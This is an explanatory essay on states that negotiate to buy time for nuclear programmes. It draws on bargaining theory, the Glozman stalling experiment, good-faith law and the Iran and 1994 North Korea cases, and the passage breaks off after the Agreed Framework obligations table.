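# Negotiating to buy time: when states that are behind use talks to gain time for their programmes

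## What does it mean to buy time by negotiating?

Between 2003 and 2005 Iran negotiated with Britain, France and Germany over its nuclear programme. During the talks, Iranian engineers finished a plant at Isfahan that prepares uranium for enrichment. Hassan Rouhani, then Iran's chief negotiator, told a council of officials in Tehran that the talks had created the "calm environment" in which the engineers could finish it, according to the translated extracts in The Iran Primer's *Rouhani in his own words*.

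A state buys time by negotiating when it enters or prolongs talks because the time helps it more than an early agreement would. Such a state, here called the laggard, is usually behind in some weapons or technology programme and may be catching up. It negotiates with the leader, a state that is ahead, or simply stronger, and wants the laggard's programme limited. An early agreement would hold the programme at a low level, but one signed two years later would have to start from whatever the laggard had built by then.

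Leaders often suspect the other side of negotiating to buy time. If they fail to recognise a delaying tactic, they may end up facing a finished programme, but if they wrongly suspect one, they may throw away a settlement or start a war.

### Stalling and what resembles it

Stalling means entering or prolonging talks mainly to gain time, with no intention of settling on terms the other side could accept. Readiness to sign something proves little, because almost any government would sign a treaty that gave it everything it wanted. A laggard is stalling only if it would refuse every offer the leader might realistically make.

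A hard bargainer can look like a staller, because it also opens with extreme demands, lets deadlines pass and threatens to leave. But it does these things to get better terms, and the leader could end the delay with a good enough offer. No offer the leader could make would end a staller's delay, at least for the moment.

Many governments want both a settlement and the time that talks give them. Rouhani's speech is a fair example of these mixed motives. In a longer translation, *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier* (2005), Rouhani called a political agreement that left Iran its nuclear fuel technology "very desirable", and also said that Iran needed time to make use of its capability. The Europeans wanted Iran to give up that technology, so even a sincere wish for an agreement did not mean that there were terms both sides would accept.

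A state can gain time by stalling during the talks, or by signing a deal and then cheating on it. A state negotiating in good faith does neither, because it is willing to settle if the other side offers acceptable terms and to keep to the settlement. A deadline puts some pressure on a state that is stalling but none on one that plans to cheat, since that state is willing to sign on time. Inspections after signature put some pressure on the state that plans to cheat but none on the one that is stalling.

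The outcome of talks does not show whether the parties negotiated sincerely. Min (2025), in *Words of War*, a study of wartime negotiation, defines sincerity by what the parties intend, so sincere talks can fail. Polish and Soviet delegates met in July 1919, five months into their war, and reached no final agreement, but they arranged to meet again in secret under cover of Red Cross prisoner exchanges. Thirteen months later, at Minsk, during the battle for Warsaw, both sides set preconditions that they expected the other to refuse. After Poland won the battle, they agreed a peace protocol within about two months. The same two governments were sincere, then insincere, then sincere again, which is a reason to judge each round of talks separately rather than rely on a general verdict about a state's character.

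### Two ways that talks give time

Talks can protect a laggard from pressure. While they continue, the leader may put off sanctions, export controls or an attack, either because it hopes for a deal or because its allies will not support coercion until the talks end. The laggard's programme then advances as fast as its own engineers can manage.

Talks can also slow the leader, if it holds back its own programme during them. Suppose a laggard is three years behind, the leader pauses for a year, and the laggard keeps working at the leader's previous pace. The gap falls to two years, even if the talks don't lead anyone to call off a sanction or a strike.

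In most of the nuclear cases, the state that is behind negotiates to protect its own programme rather than to slow the leader's. North Korea and Iran faced a United States that had possessed nuclear weapons for decades, and a small state that wants a first bomb gains little if Washington builds fewer new ones. It has more to fear from a strike on its reactor or a cut in its trade. Slowing the leader matters more when both sides are still developing the technology and what matters is how far ahead one side is, as may be the case with advanced AI.

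Neither effect requires bad intentions. A perfectly sincere laggard also enjoys the quiet while it negotiates.

### Side effects and false negotiations

The American strategist Fred Iklé gave the classic account of talks that serve some purpose other than agreement in *How Nations Negotiate* (1964). He defined negotiation as a process in which the parties put forward explicit proposals "ostensibly" to reach agreement, a word that allows for parties who want something else. *Negotiation in International Relations* (García Iragorri, 2003) lists the five purposes that Iklé distinguished. Four are kinds of agreement: prolonging an existing arrangement, restoring normal relations, redistributing something in one side's favour, and setting up a new relationship. The fifth is to produce what Iklé called side effects, which have nothing to do with agreement. These include keeping up contact, substituting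 for violence, gathering intelligence, deception, propaganda, and influencing third parties. Iklé thought that most governments pursue a mixture of these purposes, and that two parties in the same talks may pursue different ones.

In *Diplomatic negotiation*, Meerts (2014) cites a passage in which Iklé argued that a state can use talks to gain time to prepare for war, or to keep the other side from attacking until an attack no longer looks attractive. The second use protects the state from pressure, and Iklé described it some thirty years before North Korea and the United States negotiated over plutonium.

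Iklé's list shows that talks have other uses, but it does not explain why a party that wants no deal would sit through months of meetings instead of staying at home. James Wallihan's *Negotiating to Avoid Agreement* (1998) addresses this question. Negotiation scholars call the best outcome a party can get without a deal its BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". A party that negotiates to avoid agreement prefers its BATNA to any likely offer, but needs the talks to preserve it. A laggard's BATNA might be a finished programme in three years, which it can only get if nobody bombs the site before then.

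*Devious Objectives and the Disputants' View of International Mediation* (Richmond, 1998) makes a related argument about talks convened by a third party. It argues that disputants may value the process for benefits such as time to regroup, recognition or a possible ally, and may prolong it to avoid concessions that would hurt them. Scholars of mediation had tended to assume that disputants want a compromise.

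These works reason from cases and concepts. *False Negotiations* (Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv, 2013) later reported an experiment in which 38 students bargained in pairs over a factory expansion. One student in each pair represented a government agency, and the other represented a company that wanted a grant and looser rules on local hiring. They negotiated by instant message in three twenty-minute sessions over a week. Nine of the nineteen company negotiators were also told that the government official would soon retire and that the successor would offer more. Their payoffs ranked ending without a deal above reaching one, and ranked a government walkout last, but they were given no instructions on how to behave.

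Two of those nine pairs reached agreement (22%), against nine of the ten sincere pairs (90%). The nine negotiators who were stalling took about 60% longer to answer messages than sincere negotiators did, and waited 27 minutes on average before making a concrete offer, compared with 17. They made half as many statements about the issues and invented constraints, such as shareholders who had to be consulted, about seven times as often. Four of them sent a representative with no authority to sign, which no sincere negotiator did. But they also talked more than twice as much about cooperation and the benefits of a deal. Glozman and colleagues see this mix of obstruction and warmth as a balancing act, since a staller has to cooperate enough to keep the other side from walking out without ending up with an agreement.

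The government players mostly did not realise that the stallers were stalling. Asked to rate from one to five how far the other side wanted "no agreement at all", they gave the stallers an average of 2.22 and the sincere negotiators 2.00, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They found the stallers more frustrating and rated them worse on all fourteen scales of feeling and impression, but only two of the nine broke off the talks.

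With only nineteen pairs, the study could easily have missed a real ability to detect stalling. A foreign ministry also has satellites, spies and years of acquaintance with the other side, while the students had only a chat window. The payoffs produced participants who only wanted to stall, whereas real governments tend to have mixed motives. The tactics seem more likely to carry over to real diplomacy than the failure to detect them, but Glozman and colleagues caution that each of these behaviours can have an innocent cause and that only an accumulation of them should cause worry.

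*Words of War* lists eleven terms that scholars have used for bad-faith talks of this sort, from "posturing" to "phony bargaining", and criticises the literature for mostly noting that they happen without explaining when. Min argues that, in wars, insincere talks become more likely when outsiders press the parties to negotiate and the fighting has not yet shown who is winning. Outside pressure makes it easier to negotiate because nobody reads attendance as weakness, and an undecided war gives each side a reason to hope that it will do better later. A state that is behind, with a half-finished programme and under international pressure to talk, is in a somewhat similar position, though Min's evidence comes from states already at war.

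### Good faith in law

International law defines good faith in its own way, largely by conduct. In 1957 an arbitral tribunal decided a dispute between France and Spain over Lake Lanoux, in the French Pyrenees, whose waters France wanted to divert for hydroelectric power. The tribunal gave examples of how a state can violate a duty to negotiate: breaking off discussions without justification, "abnormal delays", disregard of agreed procedures, and systematic refusal to consider the other side's proposals or interests. It found that France had done none of these.

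The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, put the duty in more positive terms in its 1969 *North Sea Continental Shelf* judgment, which concerned West Germany's seabed boundaries with Denmark and the Netherlands. The Court held that states that have to negotiate must do more than go through a formal process. Their talks must be "meaningful", which they are not if one side insists on its own position without contemplating any change to it. Neither ruling obliges a state to reach agreement.

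American labour law is more detailed. Min points out that it requires employers and unions to meet at reasonable times and to sign a completed agreement, and forbids them to withhold relevant information or create an impasse over irrelevant topics. States have few comparable tools for negotiations with each other.

A state that stalls clumsily will fail all these standards. A capable one turns up on time, answers letters and makes small concessions on secondary points, much as the students in the experiment agreed to every request for further contact by e-mail. A state that is behind can therefore meet the legal standard without intending to settle.

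### Four questions to ask of any case

How a state behaves in talks reveals little about whether it is buying time, so judging a particular case requires evidence from outside the talks. Four questions cover most of the relevant evidence.

1. What did the laggard's programme do while the talks went on?
2. What would it have done without them?
3. What would the leader otherwise have done?
4. What did the negotiators say they wanted, in public and to their own side?

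A programme's progress during talks shows very little by itself, though people who allege a stall usually point to it. A plant that opens during a negotiation might have opened on the same day without one. Similarly, a programme that stands still might have stopped because the machines did not work. Rouhani told the council that Iran had agreed to suspend work only in areas where it had no technical problems, which a list of suspended activities would not show.

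It is just as easy to overlook what the leader would have done without talks. If Washington had no strike planned and no allies ready to join in sanctions, the laggard would have had the time anyway. But if Washington would otherwise have attacked within months, a few rounds of inconclusive meetings may have saved the whole programme.

These facts can establish that talks gave the state that was behind more time, but showing that it negotiated for that purpose requires evidence of intention, which is mostly what people said. Public statements are almost useless as evidence, because a state that is stalling and one that is sincere will both say they want an agreement. Private statements are better, but they are biased in their own way. An official who has just made concessions to foreigners has every reason to tell critics at home that the concessions were a clever way to delay. The best evidence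 would be records that officials wrote before the talks to decide what to ask for, but these rarely become public while the dispute continues.

### The nuclear terms

In a nuclear case, the programme's progress is measured by how far it moved along one of two routes to a bomb, making highly enriched uranium or making plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235, as roughly enough for one weapon.

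Uranium-235, the part of natural uranium that readily sustains a chain reaction, makes up only 0.7% of it. Enrichment raises that share. First, a conversion plant, such as the one at Isfahan, turns uranium concentrate into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when warmed. The gas then goes into centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin very fast and push the slightly heavier uranium-238 towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre a little richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers link hundreds or thousands in series. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5%, while weapons designers want about 90%. A plant that has reached 20% has already done around nine-tenths of the work needed to produce weapons-grade material.

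Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the used fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste. Reprocessing means dissolving that fuel in acid and separating the plutonium chemically. A state with used fuel rods in a cooling pond therefore only has to reprocess them to get bomb material, and a leader often wants to know above all whether it has done so.

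IAEA inspectors check what a state has declared by measuring material, fixing seals and cameras to equipment, and taking dust samples that can reveal traces of enrichment. They can say with some confidence that a particular reactor or centrifuge hall is idle, but it is much harder to rule out a second hall that the state never mentioned. Satellites can detect the heat from a reactor, whereas centrifuges fit into an ordinary industrial building, so a state that is behind can more easily keep working out of sight during talks if it takes the uranium route.

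## Why would a state that is catching up put off an agreement?

In the simplest theory of bargaining, nobody has a reason to put off an agreement. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed two parties who take turns proposing how to divide a prize. Either can accept the other's offer, or refuse it and make a counter-offer one round later. Both value a share received next round at a fraction δ of the same share received now. This fraction, called the discount factor, is close to one for patient bargainers and close to zero for impatient ones.

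Suppose whoever proposes keeps a share x of the prize. The other party could refuse, wait one round and keep x itself, which is worth δx to it now. So the proposer has to offer δx and has no reason to offer more. The two shares make up the whole prize, so x + δx = 1 and x = 1/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.9, the first proposer keeps about 53% and offers about 47%. The other party accepts at once because it knows that waiting would bring it nothing better.

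Real negotiations can last for years, so at least one of Rubinstein's assumptions must often be wrong. He assumes that each bargainer knows exactly what an agreement is worth to the other, and that neither grows stronger while they talk. Two sincere parties who lack that knowledge can talk for months without agreeing. If one party is growing stronger, it may want the delay itself.

### Delay between sincere bargainers

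*Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Cramton, 1992) opens with an April 1969 report in an American newspaper about a meeting at Panmunjom, on the border between the two Koreas. An American general and a North Korean general sat facing each other in silence for four and a half hours, the American waiting for the other to propose a recess, until the North Korean got up and drove away. Cramton goes on to show how silence can be rational.

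In Cramton's model, a buyer and a seller each know what an object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. For example, a seller who says her house is precious to her proves nothing, since every seller would say so. Waiting is more convincing, because a seller who would hardly mind keeping the house loses less by it than one who expects a large gain from the sale. By holding out, she shows that she is in a strong position and gets a better price.

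In Cramton's equilibrium, both sides begin by making no offer. As time passes, each grows more pessimistic about what there is to gain, because an eager partner would have made an offer by now. Eventually the less patient side makes an offer, and the other either accepts it or waits longer before countering, to show that it is in a strong position too. If there is a price that suits both, they agree after two offers at most. This is one equilibrium among a great many, so the model shows that sincere people can behave like this, but doesn't establish that they usually do.

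It can be hard for the leading state to recognise a stall, because a state that is behind may delay even if it sincerely wants an agreement. If its economy can withstand sanctions, the best way to prove this is to withstand them for a while. Until it makes an offer, it looks much like a state that will never make one.

A state also has more reason to put off an agreement if it expects the agreement to last. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) modelled two states that would both gain from cooperating but prefer different terms. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in first. Both go without the benefits of cooperation in the meantime, but the one that outlasts the other gets its preferred terms for as long as the deal lasts. Leaders who care a great deal about the future have more to gain from holding out, and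 another month of deadlock matters relatively little to them.

Let g be the gap between the two deals, c₁ and c₂ the yearly costs to each side of going without one, and r the yearly rate at which leaders discount the future. If neither side gives in immediately, the expected wait is

g / (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − g))

which grows without limit as r approaches zero. In an example of Fearon's, winning the dispute is worth 20% more than losing it and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. The expected wait is then one year, and the two sides settle within the first year about 63% of the time. If they discount by only 5%, the expected wait doubles and the chance of settling within a year falls to about 39%.

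Fearon points to border disputes, such as the one between Russia and Japan over the Kuril Islands, where both governments expect a settlement to last indefinitely and neither gives way for decades. Central banks that plan to support a currency for a few weeks also disagree about who should do what, but they have less reason to hold out. The comparison is loose because, as Fearon acknowledges, nobody can measure a government's discount rate directly. The model also allows only two deals. If states can offer any compromise in between and know each other's positions, they usually agree immediately, as in Rubinstein's model, though long deadlocks can still occur where they are unsure of each other.

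A treaty limiting a nuclear programme is supposed to last for decades, so states have reason to bargain hard over its terms, as they do in border disputes. Under Fearon's theory, we would therefore expect slow talks even from a state that is behind and means to sign and comply. Fearon adds that states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they think nobody can enforce, since they may as well hold out forever, or sign any deal and ignore it. A state that fights over every clause may therefore expect the clauses to bind it, though a state that is stalling can fight over clauses too.

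Sincere parties may also wait for another subject to come up. In *Delays and Partial Agreements in Multi-Issue Bargaining*, Acharya and Ortner (2012) studied two parties with one issue to settle now and another that will arrive later, where one party cares more about the present issue and the other about the future one. Each could have its way on the issue it values more, but if the second party gives way today, it cannot hold the first to a promise to return the favour, so it may refuse to settle until both issues can be negotiated together. A state that is behind and cares most about a peace treaty or diplomatic recognition might put off a deal on its weapons programme for the same reason. When Acharya and Ortner allow partial agreements, the parties never leave an issue wholly unresolved, and in some cases they settle part of it now and the rest later.

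### Delay when the laggard is gaining

In Rubinstein's, Cramton's and Fearon's models, both sides would be better off agreeing to the same terms sooner. But a state that is catching up can gain by waiting, because the terms it can get improve as its programme advances.

Suppose two states have a prize worth 1 to divide in each of ten periods. A deal gives the laggard a fixed share equal to its strength when it signs. The laggard's strength is 0.2 today and will be 0.5 after three periods if its programme continues. During the talks it gets only 0.1 a period, because it does not yet have the benefits of a deal.

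| What the laggard does | Periods 1–3 | Periods 4–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs now and complies | 0.2 each | 0.2 each | 2.0 |
| Talks for three periods, then signs | 0.1 each | 0.5 each | 3.8 |
| Signs now, cheats, then demands new terms | 0.2 each | 0.5 each | 4.1 |

Waiting nearly doubles what the laggard gets, so it would put off an agreement under a wide range of conditions. It would still do better by waiting if it lost up to 0.5 a period from the talks, five times what it receives during them. Its leaders would sign early out of impatience only if they valued each period at less than about 64% of the one before. They would also wait despite the risk of an attack that would leave them with nothing, as long as they thought the chance of an attack was below 47%.

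In this example, a state that is behind gains most by signing an agreement and cheating on it, so it has a reason to stall only if it expects the agreement to limit its programme. If the agreement set no real limit, the state could take the benefits immediately and negotiate for more when it was stronger. If inspections make cheating harder, stalling becomes the better way to gain time.

The example also depends on which way power is moving. If the laggard expected its strength to fall from 0.2 to 0.1 over the three periods, waiting would bring it 0.1 in every period, or 1.0 in total, compared with 2.0 for signing now. It would want a deal as soon as possible, and the leader would have a reason to delay. A state wants time if it expects to be in a better position later, whether it is ahead or behind today.

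A state that is ahead may also use arms talks to gain time if it expects that its rival cannot keep up, as the United States did in the 1950s. In June 1955 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote in a memorandum that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He thought greater military potential gave the United States its best bargaining power, which "should not be cheaply relinquished". According to Fearon, Dulles supported President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal for mutual aerial inspection as a way to deflect public and allied pressure for arms control while the United States pursued an arms race in which it was doing well.

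Whether a state puts off an agreement depends on what it expects to happen, and governments' expectations may be wrong or may conflict. Acharya and Ortner cite a 2004 model by the economist Muhamet Yildiz in which bargainers delay agreement because they are optimistic about their future bargaining power, and revise their views as the talks continue. If the state that is ahead expects its sanctions to work and the state that is behind expects its engineers to finish the programme, both may be content to wait, although at least one of them will be disappointed.

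### When the leader would rather attack

The ten-period example left out the leader's response. A leader that foresees the laggard's strength rising to 0.5 may decide to fight while it is still at 0.2. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) give the standard account of this decision. A two-period version is enough to show how it works.

There is a prize of 1 in each period. If the leader attacks now, it wins with probability p. If it waits until the second period, it wins with probability p − Δ, where Δ is the amount by which power will have shifted. The winner takes the prize from then on. A war costs the leader c_L and the laggard c_G, and both discount the second period by δ. An attack now is worth the following to the leader:

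p(1 + δ) − c_L

If the leader keeps the peace instead, the most it can get in the first period is the entire prize. In the second period the laggard will be stronger. By fighting then, the laggard could expect 1 − p + Δ − c_G, so it will not settle for less. That leaves the leader at most p − Δ + c_G, and makes peace worth at most

1 + δ(p − Δ + c_G)

The leader attacks when the first expression is larger than the second. The term δp appears in both and cancels out, which leaves

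δΔ > (1 − p) + c_L + δc_G

The left side is what the leader loses by letting power shift. The right side is the most the laggard can offer to make up for that loss, which is the part of today's prize that the leader could not expect to win by fighting, plus the costs of war that both states avoid.

If the leader has an 80% chance of winning now, war costs each side 0.1, and there is no discounting (δ = 1), the right-hand side is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. An attack is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to the leader. If power is going to shift by 0.3, peace can give the leader up to 1.0 now and 0.6 later, a total of 1.6, so a bargain is possible. For example, the laggard could offer 0.9 of the prize now and 0.6 later, which matches the value of an attack. If power is going to shift by 0.5, peace can give the leader at most 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4, so it attacks even if the laggard offers the whole prize today.

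Neither side wants this war, which leaves the leader with 1.5 and the laggard with 0.3 out of the 2.0 they could have shared. Both would do better if the laggard conceded the whole prize now and took only 0.4 later, which would give the leader 1.6. But in the second period the laggard could get 0.6 by fighting, so it would break its word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can arise without ill will or misunderstanding, since in Fearon's model each side understands the other's motives perfectly. The leader fears the peace it will have to accept from a stronger laggard, even if it doesn't expect the laggard ever to attack.

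The threshold of 0.4 applies if the leader can later push the laggard down to the least it will accept. If the laggard can do the same to the leader, the leader expects less from later bargaining, so a smaller shift is enough to make it attack. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) makes this assumption, and the same numbers then give a threshold of only 0.2. So a shift of 0.3 can be settled by bargaining if the leader expects to remain the tougher negotiator, but may start a war if it doesn't. A shift of more than 0.4 leads to war either way.

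Fearon illustrates the logic with 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise never to push hard enough in the Balkans to endanger Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. But a stronger Russia could have pushed harder and Austria would have had to accept it, so the promise would not have been worth making. Fearon doesn't think this fear caused the First World War on its own, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war.

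A laggard benefits from waiting only if the leader is unlikely to attack in the meantime. This suggests that a capable staller will offer concessions in exchange for time. In the two-period model, the laggard keeps the peace by giving the leader most of what it wants in the first period, while the laggard's own position improves. In real talks, the laggard might make a visible concession on a secondary part of its programme.

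### Why a leader may let itself be stalled

A leading state has several reasons to keep talking, even when it suspects that its rival is stalling to catch up. It may therefore not demand an immediate deal and attack if refused, even if it can work out how much its rival gains from delay.

The leader may keep talking, even when it knows the laggard is gaining on it, because its alternatives are worse. If war in the two-period example reduced the leader's payoff by 0.3 instead of 0.1, the threshold would rise from 0.4 to 0.6, and the leader would accept a shift of 0.5 rather than fight. Sanctions would hurt the leader less than war, but its allies may refuse them while talks continue.

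But living with a stronger rival has its own costs, which the two-period model leaves out. In 1953 Eisenhower wrote to Dulles that he believed the United States could deter a Soviet Union with a large nuclear force, but feared that the cost of doing so indefinitely would drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case the government would have to ask whether duty to future generations required it to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". Powell uses the letter to show that a state may consider attacking a rival it could deter if deterrence is expensive enough, although the United States kept paying for deterrence.

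The speed of the shift also matters. Under Powell's general rule, bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side has received what it could secure by force. A longer example shows why a slow rise is easier to tolerate. Suppose a prize worth 1 recurs forever, with each period worth 0.9 of the one before, so that the entire stream is worth 10. War destroys a fifth of it, so a leader with an 80% chance of winning can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4 from attacking.

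Now suppose the leader's chance of winning is going to fall from 80% to 30%. After that, the laggard could secure 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the prize by fighting, which leaves 0.44 for the leader. If the fall happens after a single period, peace brings the leader at most 1.0 in that period and 0.44 in every later one. That is worth about 5.0 today, so the leader attacks. If the same fall is spread evenly over five periods, the laggard can concede the whole prize during those five, and peace is worth up to 6.7. The leader ends up equally weak in both cases, but a slow decline gives it enough good periods first to make attacking a poor choice. A real laggard is unlikely to concede everything for five periods, so these figures are upper limits.

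A laggard can also hide how fast it is rising. In the two-period example, the leader should attack if the coming shift is 0.5 and make a deal if it is 0.3. A laggard heading for 0.5 will naturally claim to be heading for 0.3, and a leader that thinks the two equally likely is indifferent between war and peace. But secrecy is also dangerous for the laggard. If it has limited itself to 0.3 but cannot prove it, the leader may attack a programme that it would have tolerated if it knew the truth. Both the temptation to hide and the danger are greater on the uranium route, where a plant is easier to hide.

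The leader is also uncertain about what the laggard wants. Months of evasion may come from a state that is stalling, or from one of Cramton's sincere bargainers showing how long it can hold out. The leader may reasonably wait to learn more, but waiting gives a stalling state the time it needs.

European diplomacy in the 1930s shows how such uncertainty can end. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, was ready to believe that this was the first step in an expansion eastwards, but he warned against rushing to that conclusion. Powell describes the British and French concessions of those years as a series of growing offers, made in the hope that one of them would satisfy Hitler. By August 1939 Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Although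 much of the bargaining theory of war assumes that better information makes war less likely, Powell argues that in this case it made war more likely, because Britain learned that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy. A state that stalls therefore cannot count on the leading state's doubts to last, since each round of talks gives the leading state more evidence.

### Making an early deal worth signing

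A rising laggard doesn't always prefer to wait. In the ten-period example, it waited because the leader offered it only what it could get with its present strength, but the leader could offer more. Suppose the leader gets 0.7 a period during the talks and 0.5 a period after the deal. Waiting then gives the leader 2.1 + 3.5 = 5.6 and the laggard 3.8, for a total of 9.4 out of a possible 10. The remaining 0.6 is lost during the three periods without an agreement.

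Any immediate deal that gave the laggard a fixed share between 0.38 and 0.44 would be better for both sides. At 0.4, the laggard would receive 4.0 over the ten periods and the leader 6.0. The leader would be treating a state with a strength of 0.2 as though it had already half caught up, and the leader's politicians might find that hard to defend at home. But the leader would give up less than it would lose through delay, and on these numbers a sincere laggard should accept.

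The laggard has to believe the promise, however. A deal that stops its programme keeps its strength at 0.2, and the leader will be tempted to cut the laggard's share to match. If the laggard expected that cut after three periods, the deal would be worth 1.2 + 1.4 = 2.6 to it, less than the 3.8 it would get by continuing to talk. The laggard refuses to stop its programme because it cannot trust the leader once it has given up the means to catch up. A similar commitment problem leads a leader to attack because it cannot trust a stronger laggard.

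One remedy is to spread the deal out over time. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, analyse a state that extracts concessions from a weaker one by threatening war, when neither can bind itself. They find that a continuous stream of payments keeps the peace better than a lump sum, and can do so even if the payments shift the balance of power. A state still waiting for its next instalment has a reason to behave, which it would lose if it received everything at once. In a deal over a weapons programme, the leader might release sanctions relief or fuel bit by bit while the laggard dismantles its plant at the same pace. Schwarz and Sonin warn that this may not be possible when the parties dislike risk, as most governments probably do.

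Small steps can also help states avoid war when they bargain over something that makes its owner stronger, such as territory. In the model in Fearon (1996), *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, there is no war as long as a small transfer changes the odds of victory only slightly. One side makes a series of modest demands, each just small enough that the other accepts it rather than fights. But where extra territory improves the odds a great deal, these concessions end in the complete or nearly complete elimination of the weaker state. A laggard that refuses even a modest limit on its programme may fear a similar series of concessions.

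In Fearon's model, war becomes possible if some concession would make a state's chance of winning jump, as when it gains the far side of a mountain range. Powell later showed that the jump has to be fairly large. If war destroys a fraction d of what the two sides are fighting over, war is certain only if the jump is at least d/(1 − d), or 0.25 when war destroys a fifth. A first usable nuclear weapon may well be a jump of that size. If so, a leader and a laggard should find it easier to agree on a limit far below a bomb than on one just short of it, where one more step would cause the jump.

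A state that is catching up and faces attack could also agree to rise less, an option that Chadefaux models. In the model, two states divide both a territory and the military resources that determine who would win a war over it. By handing over some of those resources now, the rising state gives up its ability to demand more later, so the other state does not have to trust its promises. Under these conditions war never happens, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been.

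The two-period example shows why the laggard would agree. If power will shift by 0.5, the leader attacks and the laggard is left with 0.3. If the laggard accepts a cap that holds the shift to 0.4 or less, the leader still needs its 1.5, but up to 0.5 remains for the laggard. So a laggard that believes it will be attacked should want an early limit on its own programme, while one that feels safe should want to wait. Anything that makes the laggard feel safe before it settles, including the talks themselves, weakens its reason to settle.

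Chadefaux gives several examples of states that have bargained over power. The United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cuban missile crisis by negotiating over the missiles before they became operational, and in 1987 they agreed to limit their intermediate-range nuclear forces. India and Pakistan pulled troops back from their border in 2002. Chadefaux also mentions that France ordered its forces to withdraw ten kilometres from the German frontier on 30 July 1914, but Germany declared war on France four days later. A concession of this kind has to address what the other side fears, and Germany mainly feared Russia's growth.

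The result also depends on conditions that often don't hold for weapons programmes. Chadefaux assumes at first that there are only two states, that they know everything relevant about each other, and that they can divide their military resources as finely as they like. Third parties and domestic politics can make such a bargain too risky. A state that gives up a weapon to reassure one rival may be left exposed to another, and a government that has told its public the programme is a matter of national honour may not survive trading it away. Some kinds of power are also hard to hand over. A state that is behind can ship its enriched uranium abroad and destroy its centrifuges under inspection, but its engineers will still know how to build new ones.

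## Did North Korea use the 1994 Agreed Framework to buy time?

In October 1994 North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea stopped making plutonium. Within about six years North Korea was looking abroad for parts for a uranium enrichment plant, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. Many Americans concluded that it had signed only to gain time. If they are right, it gained that time mainly by cheating on the deal rather than by stalling, since the talks produced the agreement in about sixteen months.

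### The crisis of 1993 and 1994

In 1985 North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. According to Pollack's *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework* (2003), North Korea did not accept a full inspection agreement until 1992, almost five years late, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then found discrepancies in its data.

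American intelligence agencies believed that North Korea had secretly removed fuel from a small reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, during a 70-day shutdown in 1989, and had extracted the plutonium. Estimates of the amount range from 6 to 8 kilograms (the State Department) to 24 kilograms (South Korean, Japanese and Russian analysts), according to the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that tracks nuclear arsenals. The IAEA assumes 8 kilograms per weapon, so this would be enough for about one to three bombs. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two more sites at Yongbyon. North Korea announced in March that it would leave the NPT, but suspended its withdrawal when talks with the United States began in June.

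Robert Gallucci, the lead American negotiator, did not want the programme to advance during the talks. According to the transcript in the Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Crisis* (2003), he told the North Koreans in 1993 that he would keep negotiating only if inspectors stayed at the site. In 1994 he added the condition that the reactor not run while talks continued.

In the spring of 1994, North Korean technicians removed about 8,000 spent fuel rods from the reactor without inspectors present. Sokolski (2002) estimates in *Beyond the Agreed Framework* that the rods held 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium. That is enough for five or six bombs if each uses 5 kilograms, as he assumes, or three to four by the IAEA's measure.

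The Clinton administration threatened sanctions and planned an air attack on Yongbyon, although senior officials assumed it would start a full-scale war. Pollack notes that people still disagree about whether Clinton would have ordered the attack. In June former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, where Kim Il Sung, North Korea's founder, offered to freeze the programme in exchange for renewed talks and an understanding with Washington. Kim died in July and his son, Kim Jong Il, succeeded him. The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October.

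### Who owed what, and when

North Korea had to freeze its plutonium programme immediately, but it could wait years before accounting for its past work or dismantling anything. Those later steps depended on progress in building two light-water power reactors, which an American-led consortium called KEDO would build, mostly with South Korean and Japanese money. Light-water reactors run on low-enriched uranium and are harder to use secretly to make bomb material than North Korea's own graphite reactors. Pollack and the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* give the following sequence.

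| Stage | North Korea's obligations | Obligations of the United States and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Shut the small reactor and the reprocessing plant, stop building two larger reactors, store the 8,000 rods safely, stay in the NPT | Supply fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, and begin to lower barriers to trade |
| When a "significant portion" of the reactor project is complete | Comply fully with the IAEA, account for past plutonium, open undeclared sites | Deliver the key nuclear components once North Korea has complied |
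| As those components arrive | Ship the fuel rods abroad | Finish the first reactor, with a target date of 2003 |
| Before the second reactor is complete | Dismantle the old reactors and the reprocessing plant | Finish the second reactor |

The United States also promised to move towards normal diplomatic and economic relations, and to give formal assurances that it would not threaten North Korea with nuclear weapons.

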